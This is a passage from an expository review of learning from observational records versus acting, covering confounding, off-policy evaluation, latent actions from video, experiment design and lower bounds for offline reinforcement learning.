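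Yet a gambler about to play machine 1 would win 45% of the time on machine 2, the average of 50% and 40%, and the same is true in reverse for a gambler about to play machine 2. Always switching machines therefore wins 45% of the time, while the best policy that the randomised trial reveals wins 30%. Seeing the lights and measuring the gambler's blood alcohol would not improve the win rate, because switching is already the better choice in all four situations. The trial does not show the benefit of switching because it averages over gamblers with different inclinations, and the inclination is the only visible sign of the hidden causes.

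The 2015 paper also reports simulations of learners that play the machines themselves. Thompson sampling, a standard method, plays each machine about as often as its estimated chance of being the better one. Over 1,000 plays, it fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play. A version that took the gambler's inclination into account fell about 11 short, and one that also used the watched record fell about 1 short. In a variant of the casino, machine 1 looks better in the watched record and machine 2 looks better in a randomised trial, but the best policy is again to go against the gambler's inclination.

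A passive learner can discover the winning policy too, if there are only two machines and it has both the watched record and the inspectors' trial. Half of the gamblers are inclined to play machine 2, and they win 15% of the time when they do. Let q be the unknown win rate on machine 2 for gamblers inclined to play machine 1. The trial's 30% is the average of the two groups:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

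So q is 0.45, and the learner has found the benefit of switching without playing, which it could not have done with either record alone.

With three or more options, there are too many unknowns to work out which one is best. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time by following their inclination and 40% under random assignment. By the same algebra, switching at random to one of the other three machines would win about 47% of the time. Switching to the right machine wins 60% of the time, but the algebra does not show which machine that is.

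To find the right machine, an experimenter has to randomise within each intention by stopping each gambler who is about to play, noting the intended machine and then assigning one at random. Forney and colleagues prove that this procedure measures the missing win rates for any number of options. A passive learner could then find the best policy from the published results.

Using the policy requires knowing the chooser's inclination at the moment of choice. A gambler who has studied other people's results can use his own inclination, as long as the same hidden causes sway him in the same way. A computer that has only watched has no such inclination, though it could advise gamblers who tell it which machine they were about to play. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a computer in a car's steering wheel that senses which way the driver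 is turning and can override the turn. This works only if the computer senses the choice accurately and the road conditions don't change before it intervenes. If the driver makes two linked choices, overriding the first can change what the driver intends for the second, which makes the counterfactual harder to estimate.

Knowing a demonstrator's inclination improves a policy only if the best action depends on that inclination, as it does when everyone should do the opposite of what they intend. In the first clinic, the ordinary files and the coin-toss trial together show that treatment improves outcomes by 19 points for patients whom doctors would treat and by 11 points for the others. Treating everyone is therefore best, and knowing the doctors' inclinations doesn't change the decision.

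Della Penna and colleagues object that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical, so the data the casino's method needs may not exist in medicine. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) also makes the actions a learner may consider depend on what experimenters can do, since a counterfactual can be precisely defined and still be out of reach of any experiment.

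### Learning policies from confounded records

Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a fixed record. The record usually contains sequences of decisions, each of which affects the situation the demonstrator faces next. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that hidden causes leave the effects of actions undetermined in this setting too, even if the current state and action are enough to forecast the next state. In one of their examples, planning from the observed frequencies leads to the opposite of the best action in each of the two states.

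Ren and Liao looked for this kind of error in models trained on real intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. One model learned to predict doctors' doses from each patient's condition and earlier doses. It did well on the usual measures, with a prediction error of 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for a second model that was not given earlier doses. The researchers then changed only the patients' recorded lactate, a blood marker that rises in septic shock. As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, the first model cut treatment to about 15% below its starting level, although guidelines recommend more. The second model raised treatment by about 10%.

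Comfort care is a plausible explanation for the cuts, but the files contain no label to confirm it. The rival model also differed from the first in several ways at once. One difference was a weighting scheme based on how common each dose was, given the recorded condition, and such weights cannot remove the influence of a cause missing from the record. The test compared the models with guidelines, not with patients' survival. It does show that a model can closely match doctors' past choices and still respond dangerously to worsening illness.

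Another approach is to plan for the worst case when the record doesn't determine an action's effects. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) consider a robot that must cross a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. The demonstrator steps forward only when the wind makes it safe, so the learner, which can't feel the wind, has no data in which a step forward ends in the lava. A standard method therefore takes the short route regardless of the wind and reaches the goal in only 51% of attempts.

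Their method starts from the same split as Manski's bounds. The record contains the result of stepping forward only for moments when the demonstrator did so. For moments when the demonstrator waited, the method fills in bad outcomes drawn from a separate set of failed attempts. It then trains on simulated sequences of events in this pessimistic world. When actions vary continuously, as with a robot's joints, no two are identical, so the method also assumes that similar actions in similar situations have similar results.

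In the corridor, the pessimistic learner always took a safe route of about 39 steps rather than the 13-step short one, and it succeeded in 92% of attempts. In a second maze, the short route crosses three patches of swamp, each of which traps the robot 30% of the time. Standard learning succeeded in 35% of attempts, close to the 34% chance that all three patches are harmless, while the pessimistic learner took the detour and always succeeded. In a third task, with a simulated four-legged robot and falling rocks, the pessimistic learner succeeded in 82% of attempts and the standard learner in 63%. In this task, the pessimistic learner also trained on forced crossings, in which someone overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait, so its advantage did not come from watched behaviour alone.

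Pessimism suits all three tasks because the demonstrator waits precisely when going forward would be disastrous, and the data include some trips along a safe route. It does not suit the clinic, where the worst-case recovery rate is 27% if the clinic treats everyone and 37.5% if it treats no one. A pessimistic learner would therefore withhold the treatment, correctly predicting that at least 37.5% of patients will recover. The actual recovery rate would be 55%, but treating everyone would have raised it to 70%.

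## Learning from records that leave out the actions

Hospital files and shop ledgers record what people did, but most video does not. A cooking video shows the onions browning but not how far the cook turned the dial, and a recording of a computer game shows the screen but not which buttons the player pressed.

In Schur's film of a television, suppose one person is watching and the channel changes in half of all minutes. Perhaps the viewer presses the remote control in half of all minutes, and the channel changes exactly when they press. Perhaps they press just as often, but the channel changes 75% of the time when they press and 25% of the time when they don't. Or perhaps the set is broken and the remote control does nothing. All three explanations fit the film equally well, however long it is. Schur uses the first two to prove that one demonstrator's record does not, in general, determine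 what the actions do.

### Comparing several viewers

Now suppose that several people take turns with the television and the record includes who was watching. If the channel changes equally often for everyone, the television itself is the likely cause. If it changes more often for some people, and the television works the same way for everyone, then those people must be doing something different.

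For each viewer, the chance of each possible next picture is an average over the viewer's actions:

P(next | now, viewer) = Σₐ P(next | now, a) · π(a | now, viewer)

Here π is the viewer's behaviour policy. The film shows the left side of the equation, but both factors on the right are unknown. Schur arranges the numbers in matrices and writes the equation as P = TΠ. Each column of P holds one viewer's chances of seeing each next picture, each column of T holds the chances of each next picture after one action, and each column of Π holds how often one viewer takes each action. The learner has to split P into T and Π.

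The split relies on the exclusion assumption that the viewer's identity affects the next picture only through the action. Identity then works like an instrumental variable, except that the action it shifts is unobserved. The assumption would fail if each viewer had their own television and some of the sets were faulty, because the learner would mistake the faults for button presses. Internet footage can easily violate this assumption, since drivers in different cities may steer differently but also have different roads and weather. The split also requires the current picture to contain everything else that affects the next one.

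### Two viewers and one remote control

Suppose that the channel changes 90% of the time when someone presses the button and 10% of the time when nobody does. If one viewer always presses and another never does, the film shows change rates of 90% and 10%. These match the true rates with and without a press, but the learner does not know that the viewers are so consistent. The film would look the same if the channel changed only when someone pressed the button, and every time they did, with the first viewer pressing 90% of the time and the second 10%.

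Schur therefore has the learner choose, from the explanations that fit, the T with the smallest det(TᵀT), which is the squared volume that the actions' effects span. When there are two actions and the channel either changes or stays the same, this is the squared difference between the two change rates. This choice attributes to the actions only as much influence as the data require. Here it correctly gives change rates of 90% and 10%.

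The rule fails if the viewers are less consistent. Let one press 80% of the time and the other 20%. Their change rates are:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Many explanations fit these two numbers, including the following:

| | Change rate if pressed | Change rate if not pressed | First viewer presses | Second viewer presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
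| Perfect remote control | 100% | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| Choice of the minimum-volume rule | 74% | 26% | 100% | 0% |

The rule selects the last row, which gives an effect of pressing of 48 percentage points instead of the true 80. More footage of the same two people would not correct this. Neither would adding a third viewer who presses half the time, because that viewer's change rate of 50% lies between the other two.

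The film still shows that if there are only two actions, their change rates must differ by at least 48 percentage points. A learner that also found out how often each viewer presses, perhaps from a short questionnaire, could work out both rates. It would have two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is 90% and 10%.

### How different must the demonstrators be?

Schur's main theorem gives conditions under which the minimum-volume rule recovers T and Π exactly, apart from the names of the actions. The learner must know how many actions there are, and no action's effects can be a weighted combination of the others'. The learner can therefore recover at most two actions from a channel that only changes or stays put. The viewers' policies must also be "sufficiently scattered".

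In words, Schur describes this last condition as a requirement that demonstrators favour clearly different mixtures of actions. The formal definition is stricter than that suggests. Write each viewer's policy as a list of k probabilities, one for each action. By adding up these lists with non-negative weights, it must be possible to produce every list x that satisfies

x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖

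where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. A second clause rules out borderline cases.

With two actions, squaring both sides reduces the inequality to x₁x₂ ≥ 0, so the region contains every pair of non-negative numbers, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). The viewers' policies can produce those two pairs only if one viewer always presses and another never does. If one viewer presses 80% of the time and the other 20%, the condition fails. It also fails at 99% and 1%, but the rule would then be only slightly wrong, at 89.2% and 10.8%.

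With three actions, no demonstrator has to be completely predictable. Six demonstrators would be enough if each avoided one action and split their choices 70–30 between the other two, and no two did so in the same way. But every action needs some demonstrators who never take it.

The condition must hold separately in each situation the learner wants to understand. If drivers at a red light can stop or go, the data must include one who always stops there and one who never does. Real traffic footage is unlikely to include the second driver, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that differences between people carry information than as a guarantee about any existing collection of videos.

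Two further ambiguities are less serious. If two actions have the same effect in some situation, the learner can't tell them apart there, but a planner wouldn't need to. The learner also doesn't know which of the actions it has inferred is "press", and it might swap the names from one situation to the next. Schur proves that the names stay consistent if effects change gradually across a connected range of situations, and a few labelled examples are then enough to identify which action each name refers to. The paper proposes a way to train neural networks based on these principles but reports no experiments with it.

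### Guessing the missing actions

Engineers were training systems on unlabelled video well before this theory existed. In 2022, VPT used a small amount of gameplay with recorded key presses to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from what happened. That model then labelled a large collection of internet videos, and a second model learned to play from the labelled footage.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that policies, forward dynamics models and inverse dynamics models are all conditional distributions of the same joint distribution over actions and observations. A policy predicts the action from the situation, a forward dynamics model predicts the result from the situation and the action, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the action from the situation and the result.

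An inverse model therefore depends on whose behaviour it was trained on. When the channel changes for the viewer who presses 80% of the time, there is a 97% chance that they pressed. For the viewer who presses 20% of the time, the chance is 69%. For both viewers, a labeller that always picks the likelier action would mark every change as a press and every minute without a change as no press. A forward model trained on those labels would predict that the channel changes every time the viewer presses and never changes otherwise.

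LAPO, from 2024, initially learns without action labels. It trains two networks together. The first takes successive frames and compresses what happened between them into a short code, called a latent action. The second predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the code can carry only a little information, training favours codes that capture whatever best explains the change.

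In the television film, a code with two possible values would record whether the channel changed. The second network would then predict the next picture perfectly, with one latent action that always changes the channel and another that never does. The set's own faults would be counted as actions. This would make the actions look stronger than they are, whereas the minimum-volume rule makes them look weaker.

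The problem is small when each action has an obvious effect on the screen and little else moves, as in many games. Schur credits LAPO with showing that meaningful actions can often be recovered from video alone. The problem is likely to be worse in a street scene, where passing cars and a shaking camera may explain more of the change between frames than the actions of the person filming.

### Randomness as a natural experiment

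Even perfect labels give no information about actions that nobody took. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Two players who follow the same sound strategy always draw, so their games never contain the positions that arise after a mistake. In Ghosh's simulations, even a million games did not cover every legal position unless the players moved entirely at random.

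The proposed remedy is to make demonstrators act randomly some of the time:

P(a | s) = (1 − σ) · expert(a | s) + σ · random(a)

Here s is the current state and σ is the share of actions that come from the random source. The record contains only expert play at σ = 0 and only random play at σ = 1. This is a soft intervention. Unlike the television film, the record includes everyone's actions.

Ghosh is mainly interested in teams whose members share a plan that the record omits. Suppose two robots face a heavy door that opens only if both push, and their plan calls for pushing half the time. In a record of expert play, the door opens every time robot A pushes, because robot B pushes at the same times. If an engineer made A push at moments unrelated to the plan, the door would open for only half of A's pushes.

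Ghosh's adjustment formula corrects for this by averaging over what the other agents do:

P(next | do(aᵢ), history) = Σ P(next | aᵢ, others' actions, history) · P(others' actions | history)

For the door, the learner needs the result when both robots push and the result when A pushes alone. It weights the first by how often B pushes and the second by how often B doesn't. With expert play, A never pushes alone, so the second result is missing. With σ = 0.2, each robot departs from the plan 10% of the time, and A pushes alone in 9% of cases. The door stays shut in all of them, so the formula gives a chance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 50%, that the door opens.

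In this setting, the randomness is useful mainly because it ensures that every combination of actions occurs, though Ghosh presents it as a way to break confounding. The shared plan does confound a comparison that looks only at A. But B's actions are also recorded, and Ghosh assumes that the plan affects the next state only through recorded actions. The formula therefore removes the confounding whatever σ is, as long as every combination of actions occurs.

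Ghosh's bound on the model's error is similar. Apart from a fixed remainder, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Nσ), where N is the number of recorded steps, because how often the rarest actions appear depends on Nσ. The derivation assumes the whole team randomises together. If two robots instead decide independently when to act randomly, combinations of actions that require both to depart from the plan appear in proportion to σ², so the bound is too optimistic for small σ.

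Suppose the first clinic's record leaves out severity, a real confounder, and the doctors replace 20% of their decisions with coin tosses. They would then treat 82% of severe cases and 18% of mild ones. The record would show that 57% of treated patients recover, compared with 71% of untreated patients, so treatment would still look harmful, although less so than before. If the record also marked which decisions came from a coin toss, a learner could look at those patients alone and find the true recovery rates of 70% with treatment and 55% without it.

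### What the randomness achieved in simulation

Ghosh tested the idea on three simulated tasks. In Two-Door, agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, they must reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, so one has to wait in a recess. Ghosh trained models on records with σ between 0.01 and 0.99, then measured how well the models predicted the next state in situations far from the demonstrations.

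In Navigation and Giveway, the error fell by a factor of 10 to 100 as σ rose. In Two-Door, the error showed no such trend with about 84,000 recorded steps, but it fell roughly tenfold with about 2 million. The causal graphs the learner inferred from the records also became more accurate as σ rose.

Predictions depended more on what the demonstrators did than on whether the model used an explicit causal graph. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation disappeared when Ghosh compared models trained at the same σ, so better graphs did not explain the better predictions. An ordinary network with no graph did about as well as the models that used one. Graphs did help in some cases where the model had only partial observations, but a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none.

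More randomness was not always better. In Giveway, models trained with σ between 0.25 and 0.5 best predicted near-expert play, and error rose steeply at 0.99, where the record contained hardly any skilled behaviour. Too much randomness can also destroy the cooperation that the learner is supposed to observe.

Randomness also did not prepare the models for new surroundings. When Ghosh rearranged the rooms, the typical error rose to 1.9 times its original level for models trained at σ = 0.01 and to 5.3 times for those trained at σ = 0.99. The second group started from a lower error, so its larger ratio does not by itself show that its predictions were worse.

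In these simulations, the researcher decided how much randomness to add. A passive learner has to rely on the variation already in its demonstrators' behavior, such as slips, whims and differences in habit. These serve as a natural experiment only if they are unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Asking demonstrators for more variation is not always possible, and Ghosh advises against adding uniform randomness outside a simulator without separate safety measures.

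### A video model that requests its own data

A video world model generates footage of what would happen next. To let users control it, developers train it on clips paired with actions. In a common method, they add noise to the later frames and train the model to remove it, given the earlier frames and the action. The trained model can then start from pure noise and generate new frames for the action a user chooses.

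Such training rewards realistic footage, which a model can produce while ignoring the controls. In *OnlineWM*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that fails to follow the command "look up" during a walk. People rarely look up while walking in the training clips, so the model continues with the usual view, even though looking up is not hard to depict.

One system lets the model influence which clips it trains on. It connects an existing 8-billion-parameter model to 32 copies of Minecraft. From the current moment in each game, the simulator tries eight random action sequences and records the true results. The program measures how badly the model predicts each result, then selects one sequence to continue as a training clip. It pairs visually difficult scenes with easier actions and simple scenes with harder ones. This makes the model an acting learner, since its own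 errors help decide which actions it learns from.

A second component, which the paper calls causality-aware fine-tuning, uses the sequences that were not selected. It takes the one whose result looks most like the selected result and trains the model to tell the two apart. Both sequences start from the same moment, so the difference between them comes from the action rather than the scenery. Ordinary film can't provide such pairs because a real moment can't be replayed with a different action.

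Miao and colleagues tested the models on difficult Minecraft scenes by estimating the camera's movement in the generated video and checking it against the commands:

| Training | Movement and view both correct | Error in camera rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.0% | 0.69° |
| Randomly selected clips | 35.6% | 0.64° |
| Randomly selected clips, with contrasting pairs | 36.9% | 0.50° |
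| Requested clips | 39.3% | 0.50° |
| Requested clips, with contrasting pairs | 42.5% | 0.41° |

The full system improved accuracy by 18.5 percentage points over the original model. Randomly selected simulator clips account for 11.6 of those points, and a passive learner could have received the same clips as a file. Selecting clips based on the model's errors added 3.7 points without the contrasting pairs and 5.6 with them. The paper reports no error ranges for these figures, so the smaller differences are less certain than the overall gain.

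The benefit also depended on how the program chose sequences. In a separate comparison, always selecting the sequence the model predicted least accurately gave an accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 48.6% for random selection, and made training unstable. A large error can mean that the model can still learn something from a clip, but it can also mean that the scene is too cluttered or unpredictable to learn from.

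## What is lost when someone else chooses the actions

A passive learner still has one disadvantage when the record has none of the defects described so far. Such a record lists every action and every relevant cause, so nothing confounds the results, but the people who chose the actions were not trying to resolve the learner's uncertainty.

### How many experiments a graph needs

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments are always enough to find the whole causal graph of N variables, if N is greater than two and each experiment randomises one variable. In the worst case, all N − 1 are necessary. This happens when every pair of variables is linked, so that patterns of independence can't be used to find the direction of any arrow. If the experimenters left two variables unrandomised, they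 might never learn which of the two causes the other.

Experiments that randomise many variables at once are far more efficient than those that randomise one at a time. An experiment tests the direction of an arrow between two variables if it randomises only one of them. With 20 variables, each can have a different five-digit code of zeros and ones, excluding 11111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so each pair is tested in at least one of the five experiments. If randomising X leaves Y unchanged, either Y causes X or the two are not directly linked. Excluding 11111 ensures that another experiment randomises only Y or neither variable, which settles which is true.

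A laboratory that can randomise any number of variables at once needs log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, for N variables. That is 5 experiments for 20 variables and 10 for 1,000, compared with 19 and 999 if it randomises one variable at a time. A laboratory that can randomise only a few at once needs a number in between. With 16 variables, it needs 15 experiments if it randomises one at a time, 7 if it can randomise four at a time, and 5 if there is no limit.

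These counts assume no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selected samples, and enough data in every experiment to reveal all the independences. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore present them as a benchmark for practical strategies, which will usually need more experiments.

### Experiments picked by chance

A passive learner gets whichever experiments other people ran. Suppose a laboratory picks one of 20 variables at random each time and may pick the same one again. The learner needs experiments on 19 different variables in the worst case, and the average number of experiments before the record contains them is

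N(H_N − 1) = 20 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2) ≈ 52

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Much of the waste comes at the end. Once the record covers 18 variables, only one experiment in ten adds a new one. After 19 random experiments, the record covers between 12 and 13 variables on average, whereas 19 chosen experiments would have finished the job.

Choosing at random requires fewer extra experiments when each experiment can change many variables. If the laboratory tosses a coin for each of the 20 variables to decide whether to randomise it, 15 experiments have a more than 98% chance of revealing any graph. That is three times as many as a good design requires, but still fewer than the 19 required when each experiment randomises only one variable.

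An experimenter who picks variables at random will eventually manipulate all of them, but real experimenters avoid variables that are expensive, dangerous or out of reach. If nobody ever manipulates two linked genes in a network of 20, even a million experiments on the other 18 may not show which of the two affects the other.

### Choosing the next experiment after seeing the last

An experimenter can also use each result to decide what to try next. The worst case still takes N − 1 experiments, but many graphs take fewer. Suppose undisturbed data show that 20 genes form a line, each linked only to its neighbours, with no colliders. Every arrow must then point away from a single source gene. If the experimenter randomises a gene near the middle and only the genes to its right respond, the source lies to its left. Repeating this test near the middle of the remaining genes finds the source in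 at most four experiments.

A list fixed in advance would need ten experiments, because it has to include at least one gene from every neighbouring pair. Random picks would take about 13 on average, or 10 if the source is at one end. Someone who had already guessed the source could confirm it with one experiment.

Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, use as their benchmark the fewest experiments that would confirm a graph to someone who already knew it. They cite an earlier result that an adaptive search for the whole graph needs at most that number times a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of variables. But they show that when the learner wants to know only certain arrows, there are graphs where one experiment would confirm the answer. On these graphs, any search may still have to randomise a variable at one end of every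 arrow of interest, in which case choosing experiments adaptively saves none.

A passive learner benefits from someone else's adaptive choices mainly when both are trying to answer the same question. For example, four experiments that located the source of one line of genes do not help with a second line that the laboratory never experimented on.

### Judging a policy from someone else's log

The same problem arises when the goal is to choose actions well and not to draw a graph. Off-policy evaluation means using one policy's log to estimate how well another policy, the target, would do. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review the standard method, importance weighting. It counts each logged result more heavily if the target policy would have taken that action more often than the behaviour policy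 did:

value of target ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · target(aᵢ | sᵢ) / behaviour(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here n is the number of log entries, and sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the situation, the action and the result in entry i.

In the first clinic, where severity is recorded, a learner can use this formula to evaluate treating everyone. Doctors treated 90% of severe cases, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.9. They treated 10% of mild cases, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 10. The 225 severe and 45 mild patients who recovered after treatment then count as 250 + 450 = 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients, which is the correct 70%. But the 50 treated mild patients represent all 500 mild patients, so one more recovery among them would raise the estimate by a percentage point. If the doctors had never treated a mild case, there would be no treated mild patients to weight, and the formula could not recover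 the correct rate.

Sequences of decisions make this much worse because the weights multiply. If the behaviour policy took an action 5% of the time and the target policy always takes it, that action gets a weight of 20. Five such choices in a row get a weight of 20⁵, or 3.2 million. On average, only one logged sequence in 3.2 million contains all five, so a log of a million sequences has a 73% chance of containing none, and the estimated success rate is then zero. If the log contains exactly one and it succeeded, the estimate is 320%. A learner that can act could try the five actions 100 times and typically estimate the success rate to within about five percentage points.

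A passive learner can do better if different histories lead to the same recorded situations. It can then use every sequence that passed through a situation to estimate what each action does there, and chain the estimates together. Yin and colleagues show that the expected squared error then grows with the square of the number of steps rather than exponentially. A million sequences contain the rare action about 50,000 times at each step, which is plenty. However, the log must also cover the situations that the rare actions lead to. If the first rare treatment puts patients in a condition that no other treatment produces, only 5% of sequences reach it, only 5% of those continue with the second rare treatment, and so on, so again only one sequence in 3.2 million covers the whole series.

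Finding a good policy can require less coverage than comparing all policies. The weakest condition in the review is that the log includes the actions one optimal policy would take in every situation that policy would reach. So a log of skilled behaviour can be enough in principle, but trained networks have had trouble learning from such logs.

### A network that watches its twin play

Many game-playing networks estimate the total score that each action will eventually bring and take the action with the highest estimate. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted a 1963 psychology experiment to test whether such a network could learn from another's play. Held and Hein had coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements, and only the one in control developed adequate vision.

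The researchers trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari video games. In each pair, an acting network played, and both it and a passive twin trained on the same batches of that experience in the same order. The two had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. The acting network chose its moves from the screen, which its twin also saw, so there was no confounding.

The passive twins generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the acting networks. Halfway through training, the twins preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some scores, and the errors grew as training went on. Ostrovski and colleagues call this gap the tandem effect and looked for its cause by changing one thing at a time:

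| Change | Effect on the passive twin |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the acting network's score estimates instead of its own | Overestimates disappear, but the gap narrows only a little |
| The acting network makes more random moves | Gap narrows substantially |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous move | Little effect |
| It draws on a larger store of past play | Decline slows but mostly still happens |
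| It trains more on the same data | Play gets worse |
| It shares all but the last layer with the acting network | Gap closes |
| It also plays, and learns partly from its own games | 10–20% of its own data narrows the gap substantially, and 50% closes it |

The pattern suggests that the problem lies with actions the acting network seldom took. The record contains few examples of them, so the passive network's estimates for them are mostly extrapolation. Some of these estimates will be too high, and if the passive network always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will keep picking overrated ones. When the acting network overrates an action, it tries it, scores badly and lowers the estimate, but the passive network never gets that correction because it learns only from the other network's actions.

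A harsher version of the test began with an exact copy of a skilled player. The researchers stopped training the original but let it keep playing, and they trained the copy on the original's games. The copy's play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the copy only had to predict the scores that the original went on to get, which it learned to do well.

These experiments show a weakness of trained networks, not a limit on what can be learned from the data. A learner that kept a separate, exact entry for every action in every situation would not extrapolate, so with enough data it would avoid the problem. The networks also used a method designed for learners that choose their own actions, without the pessimism that methods for learning from fixed records often add.

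Playing some of the time does not always fix the problem. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) let the passive twin play 10% of the episodes and trained both twins on the pooled record. Across 55 Atari games, the twin that played less still did clearly worse. When groups of ten networks pooled their experience, individual members also did worse in most games than a single network that generated the same amount of data alone, though a vote among the ten often made up for the loss. Training each member to estimate the others' scores as well as its own reduced the problem.

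### World models trained on another learner's data

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning a world model avoids the tandem effect. It might seem to, because a robot's leg responds to a given command in the same way whoever sends it. The study used 31 simulated tasks and DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and then trains a policy on sequences the model generates. One passive learner received an acting learner's data in the original order, while another had all of it from the start.

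The two passive learners often did worse than the acting learner. In a simple maze, only the acting learner reached the goal. It had visited the places on its final route a median of 650 times during training. For the passive learners' routes, the medians were 37 and 54.5, so their world models were trained on far less data about the places they ended up in.

A policy trained in imagination will exploit any model errors that work in its favour. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this model exploitation and still names the mismatch between the recorded data and the policy's own behaviour as the core challenge of learning from fixed data. As in the Atari games, only an acting learner discovers and corrects such errors. But model errors do not always explain the whole gap between passive and acting learners. When Chen and colleagues gave the passive learner the acting learner's world model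 at every stage of training, the gap almost vanished in one hopping task but remained large in a task with a four-legged robot.

The choice of data made a large difference. The passive learner did even worse when trained on only the later half of the acting learner's record, a stand-in for expert demonstrations, than when trained on the full record. Expert data contain few mistakes and therefore little evidence about how to recover from one. It helped to use data from a learner that sought out whatever its model could not yet predict, but on hard tasks too much of that data was irrelevant. For one of those tasks, a demonstrator that pursued both the goal and novelty produced better data than one that pursued either alone.

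Letting the passive learner collect about 10% of the data itself largely restored its performance. A more selective version collected new data only when the world model's error on the learner's own behaviour exceeded 1.35 times its error on the recorded data. It did about as well with an average of 5.67%, not counting the test episodes needed to measure the error. On some easy tasks, the passive learner needed no data of its own and learned faster than the acting one because it had successful attempts to learn from at the start.

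### Problems that defeat any passive learner

A better algorithm might close the gaps in these experiments. A lower bound is a proof that, for some class of problems, no algorithm can succeed with less than a certain amount of data.

Zanette's *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the passive learner almost every advantage. A helper plans the best possible record in advance. The helper knows the learner's method and every problem the learner might face, but not which one it actually faces. Each entry in the record gives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next. The learner also knows that the value of any action under the best policy is a weighted sum of known features, and lacks only the weights.

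One of Zanette's problems resembles a treasure hunt. The learner can take a sure reward of ½ or dig in any of a vast range of directions. Digging gives no reward, except perhaps in one small region where repeated digging would give a total reward of 1. Every dig also gives a clue to where that region is. An acting learner works out the location from a few digs, then digs there to see whether there is a reward. A passive learner can work out the location from the same clues, but the helper had to plan all the digs before seeing any clues. Unless the record is enormous, it has no digs at some possible locations, and if the clues lead to one of those, the passive learner can't see whether digging there gives a reward.

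The record has to grow exponentially with the number of features. With 12 features and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less), the passive learner needs more than 600,000 recorded digs by Zanette's formula, while an acting learner needs 12.

The result depends on the number of steps being unlimited. If the number of steps were fixed and the feedback exact, a modest record would be enough, and so would one entry for each action in each situation if there are few situations. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that no record could meet the standard coverage condition in Zanette's problems, so poor coverage might be to blame.

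Their own lower bound holds even when coverage is good and the learner knows that the correct values are one of two candidates. Good coverage here means that no policy can reach any combination of situation and action more than 16 times as often as the record samples it. The problem is like a building with a huge number of rooms, where a player can take a sure payment or go through a door into a random room from a hidden set. In one world, the door leads to half of the rooms, and each pays out 25% of the time. In the other, it leads to a quarter of the rooms, and each pays out 50% of the time. The player should take the sure payment in the first world and the door in the second.

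An acting learner can go through the door a few dozen times and count the payouts. The passive learner has only a record of separate steps. Some entries show which room the door led to, and others show how a visit to a room ended. But the rooms in the second group are drawn from the whole building, including rooms the door never leads to, and visits to those rooms end in an outcome whose value isn't recorded. In both worlds, 12.5% of the recorded visits end in a payout, since half of 25% equals a quarter of 50%. The passive learner can tell the worlds apart only if the same room turns up more than once, and with a million rooms and 100 entries, the chance of that is below 1%.

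Foster and colleagues prove that the number of entries a learner needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations. This bound is weak for problems of moderate size, since for a million rooms it rules out success only with about five entries or fewer. It matters more when the possible situations are practically unlimited, as with camera images. A second theorem covers records that come entirely from real policies, with no unreachable rooms. In that case, the number of entries needed grows either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the length of the task.

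Neither paper shows how common such problems are. Both construct cases that hide the decisive fact as well as possible. Foster and colleagues list conditions that remove the difficulty in their setting, including fully predictable outcomes, stronger coverage and a richer set of candidate value functions.

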